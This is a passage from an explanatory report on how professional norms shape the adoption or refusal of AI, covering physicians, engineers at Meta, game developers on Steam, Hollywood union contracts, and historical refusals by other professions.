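This pattern fits the norm that the Johns Hopkins ratings suggest, which is to tolerate AI as an assistant but resist it as a decision-maker. But physicians have other reasons to keep AI out of diagnosis, including the risk to patients and uncertainty about who is liable for errors. When the association asked which regulatory action would most increase their trust in AI, clear rules on liability came first. Paperwork is also the most tiresome work that AI saves them, and 73% expected AI to reduce the administrative burden that contributes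 to burnout. Doctors who finish their notes earlier benefit immediately, whatever their colleagues think.

Physicians themselves play down their peers' influence. The association asked them to rate 21 factors that might help them adopt AI. Validation of safety and effectiveness by a trusted body was important to 88%, and assurances about data privacy to 86%. The only two factors that fewer than half considered important were a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty, at 48%, and use of the tool by physicians they knew, at 44%.

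These answers probably understate colleagues' influence, because people often don't notice it and doctors may not like to admit to following the crowd. Still, 44% is a substantial minority, and the norm among colleagues now favours adoption. Since 72% of physicians use AI for something, a doctor is more likely to know colleagues who use it than colleagues who don't.

### Where staff pushed back

Employees have sometimes made employers retreat, mostly over how companies measure AI use. Complaints led MedTech Corp to halve its target, even though headquarters had not looked at the queries. Amazon dropped its leaderboard after developers gamed it. Gaming can work as a protest even when nobody intends it as one, because it makes the measure useless.

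Meta made the largest reversal. In September 2026 it told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*. Its new review guidance dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion and let employees achieve results with AI "or other means". Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, called this a clarification and said the company had always judged people by their contributions, but some employees disagreed. WIRED reports that some welcomed the change because it freed them from pressure to use AI.

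Staff resistance was probably only one reason for the reversal. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had warned in April that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of using them. According to Gizmodo, the Financial Times reported in June that Google was limiting the tokens it supplied to Meta, which gave Meta a reason to discourage waste. About two dozen former employees had also sued in July over layoffs in May. They argued that Meta had broken antidiscrimination law because people on health or family leave could not build up AI use and were disadvantaged as a result. Meta denies the allegations.

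The retreat came after most engineers had adopted AI. As 龙 reports in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, the executives announcing the new policy said agents now assisted with 93% of code changes. They said adoption was not the goal, and that managers should look at the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. Engineers had gotten Meta to stop counting their tokens, but any who avoided AI would still have to match the output of colleagues who used it.

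Fear of losing work can also turn people against AI. Gong and colleagues note that workers may avoid it because showing what it can do might threaten their own jobs. A later issue of The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a plan at Meta to shrink many teams by 60%, assuming AI would let smaller teams do the same work. The company laid off 10% of its staff in May 2026 but called off planning for a second round in November. Reuters reported that employees were by then "in open revolt". The timing suggests their anger influenced the decision, although Meta may have had other reasons. If so, collective protest saved jobs without reducing AI use.

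Formal rules give staff more power than complaints do. Cornelißen considers token counters a sensitive issue in Germany. Employers there generally need the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before they introduce technology that can monitor performance. A German engineer therefore doesn't have to turn colleagues against a leaderboard, because the council can block it.

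## Games, film and other creative work

Video game developers are more openly hostile to AI than the programmers in Stack Overflow's surveys, and many players are hostile to it too. Players complain in public, leave bad reviews and ask shops to hide games made with AI. Even so, by October 2026, developers disclosed AI-generated content in half of the new releases on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, though the share was much lower among games with large audiences.

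### What game developers think and what they do

The *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), a report from the annual Game Developers Conference, surveyed more than 2,300 people. Of these, 52% thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, up from 30% a year earlier and 18% the year before that. Only 7% thought its impact was positive. Artists (64%) and designers and writers (63%) were the most likely to see the impact as negative, but 59% of game programmers did too.

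The rise from 18% to 52% is less certain than it looks because GDC redesigned the survey. GDC makes this comparison itself, but warns that reliable comparisons between years will not be possible until 2027. The new survey made more room for marketers, investors and other business staff. Executives and people in business operations like AI more than most (19% of each call its impact positive), so including more of them should have made the results more favorable to AI. GDC also looked for more respondents outside the United States, and the effect of that is harder to guess. Opinion probably did get worse, though, since a 22-point rise in one year is far outside the survey's three-point margin of error.

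Use did not fall with it. About 36% of respondents used generative AI at work, roughly the same as the year before, according to GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs*. What they used it for was mostly invisible to players:

| Use | Share of AI users | Rough share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Research or brainstorming | 81% | 29% |
| Emails, scheduling and other daily tasks | 47% | 17% |
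| Help with code | 47% | 17% |
| Prototyping | 35% | 13% |
| Making assets such as art and sound | 19% | 7% |
| Features that players interact with | 5% | 2% |

Fear of being found out would produce this pattern. Nobody can tell from a finished game that its designer asked a chatbot for ideas, but players study character art closely and post what they find. In the tipping model, the chance of discovery is low for brainstorming and high for artwork. The pattern has other possible explanations. Chatbots may be better at suggesting ideas than at producing a usable character model, and artists may want to keep the part of the job they enjoy.

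Upper management also used generative AI more than staff lower down (47% versus 29%). Only 6% of respondents said their company required AI, while 16% worked for companies that banned it, so a formal rule in this industry is more likely to support the norm against AI than to override it. A senior artist in Germany agreed with their employer's ban without knowing the reasons for it. A senior artist in Ukraine told GDC, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." That fear is understandable, since 28% of respondents had lost a job in the previous two years and almost half of those had not found another.

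### What Steam makes developers disclose

In January 2024 Valve, which runs Steam, began requiring developers to describe how they used AI, and buyers see the description on the game's store page. Players can also report content they believe breaks the rules, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Steam pages will now disclose which games use AI-generated content*. Valve's guide to the disclosure form, *Content Survey*, distinguishes content made with AI before release from content that AI generates during play. For the latter, developers must also explain how they will stop the system from producing anything illegal. Valve's staff compare the answers with the game before it goes on sale, while few of the academic journals that ask for disclosure make a similar check.

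Valve narrowed its AI disclosure rule in January 2026. According to PCGamesN, the new form acknowledges that many development tools now have AI built in, and says it is not concerned with "efficiency gains" from them. It asks about content that ships with the game and that players consume, such as artwork, sound, narrative and translation. McFerran (2026), in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*, takes this to mean that AI coding tools no longer need to be disclosed. But Valve's guide still lists code among the things to disclose, so developers could reasonably be unsure. Many developers already seem to make a distinction similar to the new form's, tolerating AI in the development process but objecting to it in what players see.

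The most widely quoted figures on disclosure of generative AI use in Steam games come from a Reddit user's analysis of about 63,600 games released since January 2024. *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026) reports that the share of new games with a disclosure rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 26.4% in October 2025 and 49.9% in October 2026. Art was the most common use, in 63% of disclosures, followed by text and translation (30%), marketing (26%), music (21%) and code (16%). Only 3% of the disclosing games generated content during play.

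The 1.7% is a poor starting point because the rule had barely taken effect. *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz's separate check of 53,597 games, found that the share jumped from about 1% to about 7% in February 2024, when the first games submitted under the rule came out. Measured from that 7%, disclosure has risen about sevenfold, not thirtyfold. Some of the later rise comes from games that were relabelled after release. Among AI games with significant revenue, 22% added the notice this way, and these additions cluster around the January 2026 rewrite.

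Even so, disclosures have grown faster than expected. In mid-2026, fragwyz sketched a scenario in which they would reach half of all releases in 2027 or 2028, but they reached that share that October. The yearly totals show where the growth came from. The first two columns of figures are from SteamDB, a site that tracks Steam's catalogue, as reported in GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*.

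| Year | New games | With AI disclosure | Without | Share with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 16,194 | 12% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 16,493 | 22% |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 17,243 | 42% |

An independent count, GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, gives almost the same shares. The number of games without a disclosure has not fallen. Some studios must have switched to AI while others replaced them in releasing games without it, but most of the 10,000 extra AI games seem to be additions to what developers were already releasing. Users of Itch.io, a smaller shop popular with hobbyists, were also creating more game pages, up from about 3,000 a day in early August 2026 to about 6,000 by the end of October, although 松本 notes that downloads and purchases did not double.

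People who could never draw or compose can now release a game using AI. They may not know any professional game artists and have no standing among them to lose, so a peer norm against AI may not deter them. The norm may be holding quite well inside established studios while AI games multiply outside them.

### Whether players punish AI

Successful games disclose AI use much less often. Among games released in 2026, 47% of those with fewer than ten reviews disclosed it, compared with 14% of those with at least 1,000, according to 松本. Among games with at least 50 reviews, those that disclosed AI use averaged 77% positive reviews, compared with 83% for those that did not.

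Timing explains part of the first gap, because disclosures became more common during 2026 and games released later in the year have had less time to collect reviews. To avoid this problem, fragwyz compared games launched in the same month and found that those with a disclosure reached 100 reviews, or perhaps 3,000 sales, at about 55% of the rate of other games. The ratio had not improved in two years.

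The most careful attempt to isolate the effect of AI comes from Game Oracle, a company that sells market data. It studied 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% disclosed AI use. Notebookcheck reports that games with a disclosure typically received four reviews in their first month, while games without one received seven. The gap widened when Game Oracle compared games with similar developer experience, publisher support, genre and release date, with disclosed games receiving about 53% fewer reviews. The penalty was largest for accomplished developers, and AI made no difference for low-quality games.

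Game Oracle calls this an "AI stigma", but the data can't show that players were reacting to the label. A developer who is short of time or money is more likely to use AI art and also more likely to release a weak game. According to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*, Game Oracle responds that an unmeasured factor could explain away the penalty only if it raised the odds of using AI 2.7 times and also cut reviews by 22%. A small budget could plausibly do both, so this response doesn't rule out the objection.

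A survey of players is consistent with this. GamesRadar+'s *Survey finds only 31% of Steam users have a problem with AI* reports that 31% objected to AI in games and 43% were fine with it. If the objectors had refused to buy any game with an AI disclosure and everyone else had ignored it, reviews would have fallen by about a third. Objectors may buy more games than other people, or influence what others buy, but a good deal of the 53% drop is probably due to differences in quality. An experiment that showed players the same game with and without the disclosure would separate the effect of the disclosure from that of quality, as the code-review experiment did for engineers.

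Whatever its cause, the gap differs from the penalty that colleagues impose. In the tipping model, disapproval fades as colleagues take up AI themselves, but players don't become game developers, so they don't have that reason to soften. This fits the ratio fragwyz found, which held steady while disclosures rose from about 7% of new games to about a third. For a studio with an audience, players' disapproval also directly reduces income, and that loss can be weighed against the money AI saves.

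Some games escape the penalty. Arc Raiders, which uses text-to-speech tools for characters' lines, was a huge success, and PC Gamer reports that Crimson Desert sold millions of copies after AI-generated placeholders were found in it. Developers of successful games also word their AI disclosures more carefully. fragwyz compared the notices of 138 AI games with at least 1,000 reviews and 400 with fewer than 50. In the first group, 59% used words such as "assist" or "supplementary" to play down the role of AI, compared with 41% in the second, and 21% assured buyers that a person had checked the results, compared with 12%.

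McFerran thinks the share of games using AI is almost certainly higher than the disclosed share, because developers hide their use of it to avoid a backlash. If well-known studios have more to lose from a backlash, they may hide it more often, in which case the 14% disclosed among popular games understates how many of them used AI.

### Refusals, accusations and a lost award

Some studios have made refusing generative AI part of their public identity. Nathan Grayson keeps a list of them, quoting each studio's reasons, for Aftermath, a games site firmly opposed to AI (*All The Video Game Studios That Refuse To Use Generative AI*, 2026). Aetheric Games argues that nobody can verify whether the creators of the training material agreed to its use, so all AI output must be treated as unethical. Abandoned Sheep wants its games to have "a human connection". À La Mode Games objects to theft and environmental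 damage, and adds that its staff enjoy making things and find it easier to work without AI.

The studios at the top of Grayson's list are small independents, and the last of these reasons suggests that some of them lose little by refusing AI. Refusing may even help them, since a promise to avoid AI can attract players who dislike it. But such a promise is most valuable if buyers can check it, and they are not very good at that. Players accused Abandoned Sheep of using AI for promotional art that an artist had made by hand in 2022. The studio commissioned a second picture from the same artist, and players accused that one too. Because players make mistakes like these, avoiding AI doesn't fully protect a studio from the stigma, so studios have less reason to avoid it.

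Disclosing even minor AI use can also cause trouble. In June 2026, players noticed a statement on the Steam page for a Tomb Raider remake that AI-assisted tools had supported some early exploration and temporary content. Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026) describes the uproar that followed. A developer watching this would learn that honestly disclosing minor use can attract as much anger as disclosing extensive use. Similarly, Atlassian's raters marked down a colleague for merely mentioning AI.

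In the best-known case of punishment, the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes, best debut and game of the year, from Clair Obscur: Expedition 33, a French role-playing game that won many of the major awards for 2025. The Indie Game Awards bar games made with generative AI, and the developer, Sandfall Interactive, had left some AI-generated placeholder images in the game at launch, though it later replaced them. A few weeks later, Valve was relaxing its own AI disclosure rule for Steam (McGlynn, 2026, *Valve softens Steam AI disclosure*).

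The retraction shows that this kind of sanction can change how studios use AI, but only to a limited extent. The organisers had a written rule and could enforce it without anyone else's agreement, which made them stricter than most players. But the game kept its other awards and its sales. Studios that care about independent awards now have a reason to check for stray AI placeholders before release, but much less reason to stop using them.

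Individual artists have tried to shame the whole practice. After the October figures came out, the animation director Samuel Deats called generative AI an "art heist" and wrote "shame on developers who use it and platforms who allow it", as McFerran reports. Platforms matter because they can influence newcomers whom peer disapproval doesn't reach. Itch.io has added a filter that lets customers exclude AI games. Steam users have asked for one too, but Steam doesn't have it, and 松本 reports that Valve would rather improve the shopping experience than restrict who can sell. A filter would leave developers free to use AI while letting players who object avoid seeing their games. Like the journals' disclosure rules, it would also penalise developers who disclose their use of AI, unless Valve got better at catching those who conceal it.

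### How writers and actors put the norm into contracts

Game workers have strong views but little power to enforce them. In the GDC survey's American sample, 82% supported unionisation, but only 10% of respondents belonged to an industry-wide union and 2% to a union at their own company. Film and television writers and actors have much more power, because most large American productions hire through their unions. In 2023 the writers went on strike for 148 days and the actors for 118, and both made AI a central issue.

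The agreement that the Writers Guild of America reached that year does not ban AI. It deals with the ways in which a studio could use AI against a writer:

- Nothing that AI produces counts as literary material or source material. A studio cannot give a writer a chatbot's draft and then pay less or withhold credit on the grounds that the writer only adapted it.
- A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.
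- A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, though a writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.

The last term matters most for peer norms. It removes the employer's pressure to use AI, so writers who dislike the technology don't need courage to refuse. Writers can still choose to use AI, and the main deterrent remains the contempt of other writers, which works only if those writers find out.

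The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, focused on digital copies of performers. Under its 2023 agreement, a producer who wants to make or use a digital replica of an actor generally needs the actor's consent, and must describe the intended use and pay for it. Protection against synthetic performers, which are artificial characters that don't replicate any particular actor, is weaker. A producer who wants to use one in place of a human must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but the union can't veto the use. Video game performers, who work under a separate SAG-AFTRA contract, struck over AI in July 2024 and won their own rules on consent and disclosure a year later.

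Neither of the 2023 agreements settled whether companies may train AI on existing scripts and performances. The Writers Guild only reserved the right to argue that training on its members' work is forbidden. Game developers who call AI theft are making the same complaint. It is the hardest one for a union to resolve through bargaining, because many of the companies that train AI models do not employ writers or actors and have not signed either agreement.

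These contracts turned beliefs that many writers and actors already held into enforceable rules. A writer whose studio breaks the terms can file a grievance, whatever the studio's executives think of AI. Many writers would have liked studios to keep AI out of scripts altogether, but the contracts instead gave them control over credit, pay and consent. The contracts shape how studios use AI much more than they slow its adoption.

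### Who can afford to refuse

Illustrators are among the strongest critics of AI and the least protected from it. Most are freelancers without a union contract, so clients can replace them with AI without breaking any rule. The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members in early 2024. Of the illustrators who responded, 26% said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. A larger share of translators, 36%, said they had lost work.

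These are members' own explanations of why they got less work, and clients who stop calling rarely give a reason. People worried about AI may also have been more likely to respond. Records from the freelance marketplace Upwork are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers in occupations strongly affected by AI with other freelancers, before and after new AI tools came out. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing-related work got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. The economists found similar losses in visual work after image generators were released. A strong record did not protect freelancers, and the best may have lost more than the rest.

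Those losses came within months of the first widely used tools, which were much worse than today's. They also show why an illustrators' norm against using AI can't protect illustrators' income. Even if every illustrator refused to use an image generator, a client who wanted a cheap picture for a brochure could still generate one. The norm would have to bind the people who commission the work, and most of them are outside the profession.

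An illustrator who refuses AI therefore depends on clients who have their own reasons to pay a person. Picture book publishers have such reasons, since readers look closely at the art and the illustrator's name is on the cover. So do game studios whose players search promotional art for signs of AI. Illustrators with a recognisable style or a loyal audience can refuse and may gain from saying so, and the same goes for independent studios like those on Grayson's list. Screenwriters covered by the Guild's agreement can refuse because it bars studios from requiring them to use AI.

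Refusing AI is hardest for salaried artists whose employer requires it, like the one in Ukraine, and for freelancers who supply work that nobody looks at for long. A solo developer with no money for art could refuse, but would probably end up with a game without art or no game at all. Players' disapproval is also not much of a threat to a developer who has no players yet. Of the games, demos and add-ons that launched on Steam in November 2026, 83% never had more than ten people playing at once, according to GamesRadar+.

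## What other professions have refused to do, and for how long

Illustrators and game artists who refuse AI are trying something other occupations have tried before. Physicians have refused to help with executions, psychologists to take part in interrogations, and biologists to run experiments they thought dangerous. Musicians' unions have opposed synthesisers, and large Japanese companies spent decades avoiding layoffs. Some of these refusals lasted, while others ended within a few years.

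| What people refused to do | Who enforced the refusal | What refusing cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with executions (American physicians) | Medical associations and a certifying board | A fee, which reached $15,000 per execution in Oklahoma | California has scheduled no execution since 2006, but other states find willing doctors |
| Take part in military interrogations (American psychologists) | Their association, through licensing rules | A few postings at military sites | The military withdrew psychologists from work with detainees |
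| Run certain recombinant DNA experiments (biologists) | Peers, then the main funder of research | Some months of work | Everyone complied until safety rules replaced the pause |
| Start pregnancies with edited embryos (scientists) | Peers, then governments | A market that nobody has yet proved | One scientist broke the norm in 2018, and start-ups now want to follow |
| Cut permanent staff (Japanese companies) | Newspapers, unions, recruits and customers | Wages for employees the companies no longer needed | The norm weakened during the 1990s |
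| Accept synthesisers (musicians' unions) | Union contracts and votes | Work with a new instrument | Synthesisers became ordinary instruments |

### Physicians and executions

In February 2006 California was about to execute Michael Morales with three drugs, one to make him unconscious, one to paralyse him and one to stop his heart. Morales argued that he might be awake for the second and third, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, a non-profit that tracks capital punishment. A federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, told the state to fix that problem or have medical experts check that Morales was unconscious. The state hired two anesthesiologists, who withdrew hours before the execution when they learned they would have to help directly. Officials then looked for a doctor, nurse or other licensed person to give the injection, but found nobody and postponed the execution indefinitely,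 the Associated Press (2006) reported.

The doctors' refusal stopped the execution because the judge had required a medical professional. California has not scheduled another, though courts and politicians are much of the reason. In December 2006 Fogel ruled that the state's procedure could lead to unconstitutional outcomes, and in 2019 the governor declared a moratorium. Vu's *Death Penalty on Hold* reports that similar clashes between medical ethics and court orders halted executions in Missouri and North Carolina. In 2008, however, the Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's similar three-drug procedure.

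Medical opposition has had less effect where states can choose their own doctors and keep their names secret. In 2011, 33 of the 34 states with the death penalty allowed or required physicians to participate in executions, according to Medical Xpress (2011). The American Board of Anesthesiology had just decided to revoke the certification of members who did so, though an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, argued that this went too far. State medical boards can discipline doctors for ethical violations, but *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions* (Alper, 2009) concludes that most death-penalty states leave the boards little power to discipline doctors for taking part in executions. According to a Death Penalty Information Center summary of another article, Alper also found that many doctors regularly take part.

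*Oklahoma Raises Pay for Execution Doctors From $300 to $15,000 Per Execution* (Clarke) reports that by early 2022 the state was paying the higher fee and still refusing to name its doctor. The fiftyfold rise suggests that willing doctors were hard to find. In the tipping model, Oklahoma raised the doctor's private gain and, through secrecy, lowered the chance of discovery. The medical norm may keep most physicians away from executions, but a state needs only one or two. How much a refusal matters therefore depends on the replacement effect, the extent to which someone else does the work that a refuser declines.

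### Psychologists and interrogation

After the September 2001 attacks, psychologists helped design and supervise harsh interrogations for the CIA and the Pentagon. The Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy* reports that officials relied on psychologists more than on psychiatrists, partly because they thought the American Psychological Association was more supportive. The psychiatrists' association had tougher ethics rules, which helped shift the work to psychologists.

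Many psychologists objected, and in 2008 they forced a referendum, the first of its kind in the association, and voted against serving at detention sites that broke international law. Physicians for Human Rights (2008), which had campaigned for the change, called the vote a dramatic reversal. But psychologists were still working at the American prison in Guantánamo Bay seven years later. The association's *Resolution to Amend the 2006 and 2013 Council Resolutions* (2015) was meant, according to its full title, "to Further Implement" the 2008 vote.

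That resolution followed a report by David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, who found that association officials had colluded with the Pentagon to keep the association's ethics policy permissive. The council passed the resolution 156 to 1 (Rhodes, 2015, *APA votes 156-1 to end psychologists' participation in interrogation*). It bars psychologists from national security interrogations. It also bars them from treating detainees at sites that violate human rights law, unless they work for the detainee or a human rights organisation.

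The new rule changed behaviour within months because many states use the association's ethics code when they license psychologists. General John Kelly, who oversaw Guantánamo, withdrew psychologists from work with detainees to protect their licences. He didn't have to share the association's view of interrogation. Psychiatrists, nurses and medical corpsmen took over treating the detainees.

The ban came too late to prevent the abuses that had prompted it, and the military said it was no longer interrogating anyone at Guantánamo. The ban still inconvenienced the Pentagon, which in January 2016 asked the association to lift it. The ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations* reports that the Pentagon feared it would have trouble recruiting and keeping psychologists. The Pentagon also asked the association to confirm that the ban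 was a policy and not an ethical mandate, a distinction that matters if licensing depends on the ethics code.

Military psychologists tried again in 2018, proposing that they be allowed to treat detainees. They argued that the ban deprived prisoners of care, since the military did not admit civilian psychologists. Human rights groups opposed the change and the council rejected it by two to one, according to The Intercept's *Psychologists Vote Not to Return to Guantánamo Amid Heated Debate* (2018). Refusing required no sacrifice from most psychologists, because the association has many members and no more than 12 served at Guantánamo in 2015. Any harm from the ban probably fell more on detainees.

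### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was working with DNA from a virus that can cause tumours. He agreed to stop after a colleague, Robert Pollack, raised the worry that the virus's genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces both the fear of recombinant DNA and the excitement about it to experiments that two of Berg's graduate students planned, ran and in some cases abandoned.

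In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until a conference could assess the risks. Many scientists protested, but they all observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict guidelines.

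The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, issued those guidelines in 1976. Low-risk experiments needed only standard laboratory practice, while the riskiest needed airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only one in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed controls, but none became law. The NIH could enforce its guidelines without a law because it funded most of the research and could withhold its money.

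Biologists gave up little by complying. The letter named particular experiments and promised a conference, so those who stopped knew the question would soon be reviewed. Few laboratories could do the work, and those that could had to publish their results to get credit. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) report that officials relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated, until most such experiments needed no regulation at all. Both helped organise Asilomar and may overstate its success, but the National Library of Medicine agrees that the pause slowed progress only briefly. The biologists' norm stopped some of the research for about seven months and shaped the research for years.

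### Embryo editing after He Jiankui

Berg and Singer also wrote in 1995 that many scientists thought heritable changes to human genes should not even be considered without clear benefits and complete safety. That view became an informal moratorium on editing human embryos, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui broke it, and the world found out only in 2018, when he announced the birth of babies whose embryos he had edited. China then charged him with illegal medical practices, and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*.

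After that, scientists who shared He's aim had good reason to wait, but some investors and entrepreneurs no longer want to. Undark (2026) names three companies that reportedly hoped to develop embryo editing for use in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Preventive has $30 million, and its backers include the chief executives of Coinbase and OpenAI, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after about four months because its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics was testing its methods on cells in New York.

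These companies are small, but they have been able to recruit people from inside the field. Manhattan Genomics announced scientific contributors that included a prominent fertility doctor and two reproductive biologists from a major primate research centre. These people have reputations to lose, so their willingness to be named publicly suggests that the stigma has weakened in parts of the field.

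Professional bodies have responded by restating the norm. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeats a call by three organisations in cell and gene therapy for a ten-year moratorium. One of them, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents the industry. Companies that treat living patients may fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage them too. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argue for waiting at least ten years because of the lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. The lack of medical need also helps explain why the norm has lasted, since companies have less money to make by breaking it. If parents came to want edited embryos for other reasons, such as height or intelligence, the profits could be much larger.

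### How Japanese companies came to cut staff

Large Japanese companies used to hire people straight from school or university, train them and keep them until retirement. Companies adopted this custom of permanent employment in the 1920s to keep scarce workers and extended it after the Second World War to calm militant unions. By the 1980s nearly all large companies promised it to the men they hired as regular employees, and many people regarded it as part of Japanese culture. Then the stock market fell, the economy stagnated, and managers came to believe they had too many staff.

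Ahmadjian and Robinson (2001), in *Safety in Numbers*, followed 1,638 listed companies in 18 industries from 1990 to 1997 and recorded a company as downsizing in any year when its workforce shrank by at least 5%. They counted reductions made by any method, including hiring freezes, early retirement, transfers to affiliated firms and layoffs.

| Year | Companies that cut staff by 5% or more | By 10% or more |
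|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 1991 | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| 1992 | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 1993 | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| 1994 | 15.9% | 7.4% |
| 1995 | 20.5% | 8.5% |
| 1996 | 24.0% | 7.1% |
| 1997 | 22.2% | 7.5% |

By 1997 more than half of the companies had made a cut of at least 5%. Economic pressure started the cuts, since companies with low profits or weak sales growth were the most likely to make them. But the norm affected which companies went first. Among companies that performed equally well, large ones held out longer than small ones, and old ones longer than new ones. Companies that paid well for their industry also held out longer, as did those that graduates had ranked among the most attractive employers. Companies with more foreign shareholders cut sooner, perhaps because American and European investors thought layoffs were a normal way to raise profits.

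The companies that held out had more to lose, because newspapers watched them closely, they depended on attracting the best graduates, and their highly trained employees might become less committed if they lost trust in the company. Ahmadjian and Robinson give the example of Pioneer, an electronics company that told 35 senior employees in 1993 to choose between retirement and dismissal. The press covered this prominently as a sign that permanent employment was ending. Pioneer withdrew the ultimatum within weeks, reportedly because of the publicity and pressure from its union. A few years later, similar announcements by other companies attracted little attention.

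Ahmadjian and Robinson use "safety in numbers" to describe how a company's size, age, reputation and pay held it back less from cutting staff when more companies had done so in the previous three years. Their estimates imply that size, pay and reputation stopped restraining a company with an average record of losses once about 15% of companies a year were cutting staff, around 1996. Age stopped restraining such a company when the share reached about 19%, roughly a year later.

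This norm failed because Japanese newspapers and the public, though they still disliked layoffs, could no longer single out each company when there were thousands of reports of restructuring a year. In the tipping model, by contrast, people stop disapproving once they do the same thing themselves. Game studios' players may likewise never soften towards AI, but an AI-generated picture that would be a scandal in one well-known game may get little attention once a hundred games have them.

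The Japanese pattern could have other explanations. Large companies endured more years of losses before cutting, and may have waited because they could afford to, but the effect of other companies' cuts remained when Ahmadjian and Robinson allowed for this. Layoffs might also have become fashionable, as in the United States, where companies seemed to cut staff to please shareholders whether or not they needed to. But cuts in Japan remained closely tied to poor results. General pessimism was not growing either, since the economy began to recover after 1994 while cuts continued to rise. Still, the likelihood of cutting rose each year even after the researchers accounted for what other companies were doing, and eight years of data from one country cannot rule out everything else that changed over the period.

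Companies could trim their workforces as others had done, but those that cut deeply still stood out. Cuts of 10% or more remained rare, and for cuts that large, the actions of other companies gave clear protection only to firms with high reputations.

Research in the United States found that the largest companies were the most likely to cut staff, because shareholders watched them closely and rewarded cuts. Visibility strengthens whichever norm the audience holds, so it led American companies to downsize but made Japanese companies hesitate. This also fits the contrast between the code-review experiment and Meta's leaderboard.

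Permanent employment persisted, however. Kambayashi (2015), in *The Unchanging Face of Japanese Employment*, argues from labour statistics that Japan's traditional employment practices are "alive and well". The two findings are compatible if companies shrank mostly by hiring fewer people and moving staff elsewhere. A company could then cut its workforce by 5% and still keep its promise to most of its existing employees. On this reading, the norm survived but narrowed from a rule against shrinking the workforce to a rule against dismissing employees.

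### Musicians and synthesisers

Musicians' unions tried to protect their members from synthesisers, which could imitate their playing. In the late 1960s the American Federation of Musicians, fearing for session players' jobs, negotiated limits on the use of the Moog synthesiser in commercial recording. In 1982 a London branch of the British Musicians' Union voted for a ban on synthesisers after the singer Barry Manilow toured with them in place of an orchestra. Neither effort did much to slow the instrument's adoption.

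The musicians' unions had little power over the people who decided whether to use synthesisers. Anyone could buy one, many bands that used them had never depended on session work, and producers saved the wages of a string section. Listeners did not object. Union members disagreed among themselves, since a keyboard player could earn a living from the machine that threatened a violinist's work. Illustrators face similar difficulties with image generators, though their audience is more divided.

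### What the lasting refusals have in common

People can uphold a refusal more easily when they agree on what breaks it. Biologists knew which experiments to stop, and psychologists know whether they are in an interrogation room. Japanese managers could shrink a company in several ways, some of which hardly looked like a breach. Even in the execution case the boundary was unclear, since the two anesthesiologists in California first accepted a role they thought was only monitoring.

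Colleagues must also be able to find out about breaches. Oklahoma keeps the identities of its execution doctors secret, which protects them from their peers, whereas the military knew which psychologists it had posted to Guantánamo. The number of people who can do the work matters too. When only a few dozen laboratories can run an experiment, they can all agree to stop, but an execution needs only one willing doctor.

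The clearest difference between the refusals that succeeded and those that failed seems to be financial. Most psychologists and physicians gave up nothing by refusing, and biologists gave up a few months. Japanese companies were losing money by keeping staff, and record producers could save money by using synthesisers. Refusals also lasted longer when a formal rule followed, because a rule applies even to people who do not care what their colleagues think. Japanese courts limited dismissals, but no rule stopped companies from hiring fewer people.

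| Case | Clear line | Visible breaches | Few people able to do it | Little money forgone | Formal rule followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | Mostly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Executions continue in other states |
| Interrogation | Yes, from 2015 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Survived a challenge in 2018 |
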